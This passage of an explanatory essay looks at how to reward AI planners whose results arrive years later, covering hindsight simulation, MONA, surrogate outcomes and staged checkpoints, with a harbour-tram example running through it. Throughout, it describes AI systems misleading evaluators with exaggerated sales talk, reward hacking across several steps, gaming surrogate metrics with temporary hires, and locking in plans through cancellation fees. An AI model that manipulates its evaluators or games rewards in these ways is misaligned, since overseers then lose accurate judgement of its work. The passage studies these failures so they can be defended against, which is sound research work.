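| True score (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
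| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first row shows the problem with foresight feedback. People rated the two chatbots almost equally before they knew the outcome, although one served them much worse.

The simulation doesn't have to be perfect. When a rating depends on what the evaluator expects, the AI system can raise the rating by changing those expectations. In RLHS, the simulator predicts the outcome without reading the chatbot's sales talk, so the chatbot can't change that prediction by exaggerating. When Liang and colleagues replaced the large simulator with the small model that the chatbot was built on, the simulation was less accurate, but the true score was still 0.12.

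### When the simulator is wrong about year five

The shopping simulator only had to check whether a product had a certain feature, which is easy. A harbour simulator would have to predict how many people will work in the district in five years, the same forecast the official found difficult. Simulation moves this forecast from the official to the simulator without making it easier.

Random errors matter less, because the city can run the simulation many times or use several simulators. Repeated runs also show the official a range of outcomes. A single detailed story about 2031 could make one future seem too likely, as scenarios for the break-up of Canada did for Tetlock's experts.

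A systematic error is more dangerous. If the simulator underestimates the effect of every tram by 400 jobs, it will show 100 extra jobs for the tram instead of 500. The official will then prefer the grants, which show 200, however many times the simulation runs, and the planner will learn to avoid trams. Hiding the planner's persuasive arguments from the simulator doesn't help, because the error depends on the content of the plan.

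Liang and colleagues prove that feedback improves as the simulation covers more time. If each year's value lies between 0 and 1, and each year counts γ (the Greek letter gamma) times as much as the year before, then simulating up to year N can misstate the difference between two plans by at most

γ^(N+1) / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.95, the largest possible total is 20. The limit on the error is 14.7 if the simulation stops at year five and 5.3 if it stops at year 25. An official who wants the later years to count therefore needs a long simulation. The proof covers only the error from omitted years and assumes that the simulated years are accurate. In reality, a longer simulation reduces the error from omitted years but increases the error in the simulated ones.

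Hindsight about a single plan can also mislead. Liang and colleagues describe a customer who wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. The chatbot trained with partial hindsight said that only the $950 model had them, although a $770 model did too. The customer learned that the dishwasher they bought was suitable, but not that a cheaper one would have been too. Similarly, a harbour simulator has to show the district with the tram, with the grants and with neither, so its output is a causal forecast.

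Farquhar and colleagues object that hindsight feedback can bring back multi-step reward hacking. RLHS addresses a chatbot that misleads its evaluator in one conversation, while MONA addresses a planner that takes several steps to arrange an outcome that scores well. If the simulator counts anyone who works in the district for a day, the festival plan will look excellent in hindsight. Farquhar and colleagues would keep foresight feedback and use other methods to counter flattery. Their loan experiment supports the concern, but it used a frozen decision-maker instead of the RLHS simulator, so nobody has compared the two methods directly on a long task.

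In a related method, described in *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026), a model learns from completed interactions to predict, before it acts, what will matter in a task. This could help with tasks that finish quickly, but the model would still need to learn from completed five-year plans to predict what will matter over five years.

### Rewarding early results

A city that doesn't trust simulations could wait a year and reward the AI according to the results so far. Researchers already use early results, called surrogate outcomes, to estimate the later effects of trials. Using them as a reward is common in online advertising and recommendation, where a company may wait months to learn whether a customer stays.

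*Impatient Bandits* (2025) studies how a recommendation system can choose between items when the real reward comes late and some items have little history. It treats early outcomes as imperfect signs of the final reward, while some earlier work assumes they are perfect surrogates. Because early outcomes can be noisy, an evaluator should shrink an estimate based on them towards the average for similar plans. For example, a city that treats first-year results as a perfect guide will give too much credit to plans that were lucky in that year.

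The city still has to predict how early results relate to later ones, and that relationship can differ between plans. In the first year, tram works might close several streets and eliminate 100 jobs in the harbour district, while the grants add 150. If the city rewards first-year jobs, the grants score higher, even though the tram would have brought 300 more jobs than the grants by year five. The city could measure something more relevant to the tram, such as new leases near the planned stops, but then it would have to decide how many leases are worth one job created by the grants.

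An advertising system in *DMRL* (2026) partly addresses this by predicting long-run reward from early signals, audience features and information about the intervention. A city's prediction formula could also take the type of plan into account, since a new job beside a half-built tram line is probably a construction job. But the formula would need records of similar tram projects from the past, and there may be very few.

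Using a surrogate as a reward can also break its link to the long-run outcome. Suppose that in the city's old records, every ten extra jobs in year one went with six extra jobs in year five. A planner could propose paying firms to hire 400 temporary workers. The formula would predict 240 extra jobs in year five, more than the grants' 200, but the contracts would end after a year and the true effect would be zero. The surrogate index gave useful estimates in past trials, but nobody had designed those treatments to score well on it, whereas an AI planner trained on the index would look for plans that score well.

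### Judging a plan in stages

The city could also approve only part of a plan, look at the results and then decide what to do next. The reward for each stage would be

results observed during the stage + approval of the position at its end

This is close to a version of MONA that Farquhar and colleagues describe, in which the planner optimises real rewards for a fixed number of steps and relies on approval for everything after that. They expect longer stages to produce better plans but also more opportunities for reward hacking, and suggest using the longest stage that the evaluator can judge accurately. Looking further ahead doesn't always help. In one of their small examples, an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 points, while one that looks two steps ahead earns −91 because it is drawn into a trap just beyond its horizon.

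The second term in the formula is essential for long-run plans. After two years, the tram line might be half built, and the district might have lost 100 jobs because of it. An official who counts only results so far will cancel it, and a planner trained on such decisions will stop proposing trams. To judge the half-built line fairly, the official has to predict what it will be worth when it opens.

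That forecast gets easier with time. If unforeseeable shocks accumulate as in a random walk, the typical error for year five is 23% smaller when the official forecasts it from year two than from the start, and 55% smaller from year four. But by year four the city has spent most of the money, so a better forecast can change less. Checkpoints are most useful when an early, cheap stage provides a lot of information, such as a ground survey before the city orders any trams.

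A checkpoint can help even if the judgement made there is sometimes wrong. In the example of waiting a year to learn whether the economy will boom or slump, suppose the official judges correctly 80% of the time. Choosing the plan that looks better at that point then brings an average of 600 jobs, or 550 after subtracting the 50 lost by waiting, compared with 500 from choosing the tram at the start. At 70% accuracy, waiting brings no benefit.

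Yearly checkpoints would also give an official 40 rounds of feedback in a 40-year career, compared with eight for five-year plans. Most of that feedback would be about one-year forecasts, so it could make the official much better at spotting a project in trouble without improving their judgement of what a finished tram line is worth.

Researchers have begun to study AI agents in this way over shorter periods. *ReLiveGym* (2026) tests agents on several weeks of replayed real events and scores their commitments as the outcomes become known. In one set-up, each agent receives a daily record of its past commitments, what happened and how many false alarms it raised. In another, three agents compete. Each day the researchers accept only the commitments of the agent with the best record so far, and they drop weaker agents on days two and seven. A city could let several planners compete in the same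 way on small projects, but good results in the first week may be weak evidence of how well a planner will do in year five.

Staging can also recreate the problem that MONA tries to solve. If training rewards a planner's early steps for results at later stages, the planner can learn to choose easy targets for the next checkpoint, or to postpone a plan's drawbacks until after it. To prevent this, the city can use the results to decide whether to continue, but not to change the rewards for earlier steps. This removes the incentive to prepare for later checkpoints, but the planner then has to rely on the official's approval to learn which preparations are worthwhile.

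Finally, checkpoints work only if the city can still change course. A planner might propose a contract with such a large cancellation fee that no later result could justify stopping the tram. The official can see the fee before signing, so she can mark down the first stage for it even when nobody can predict how many jobs the tram will bring.
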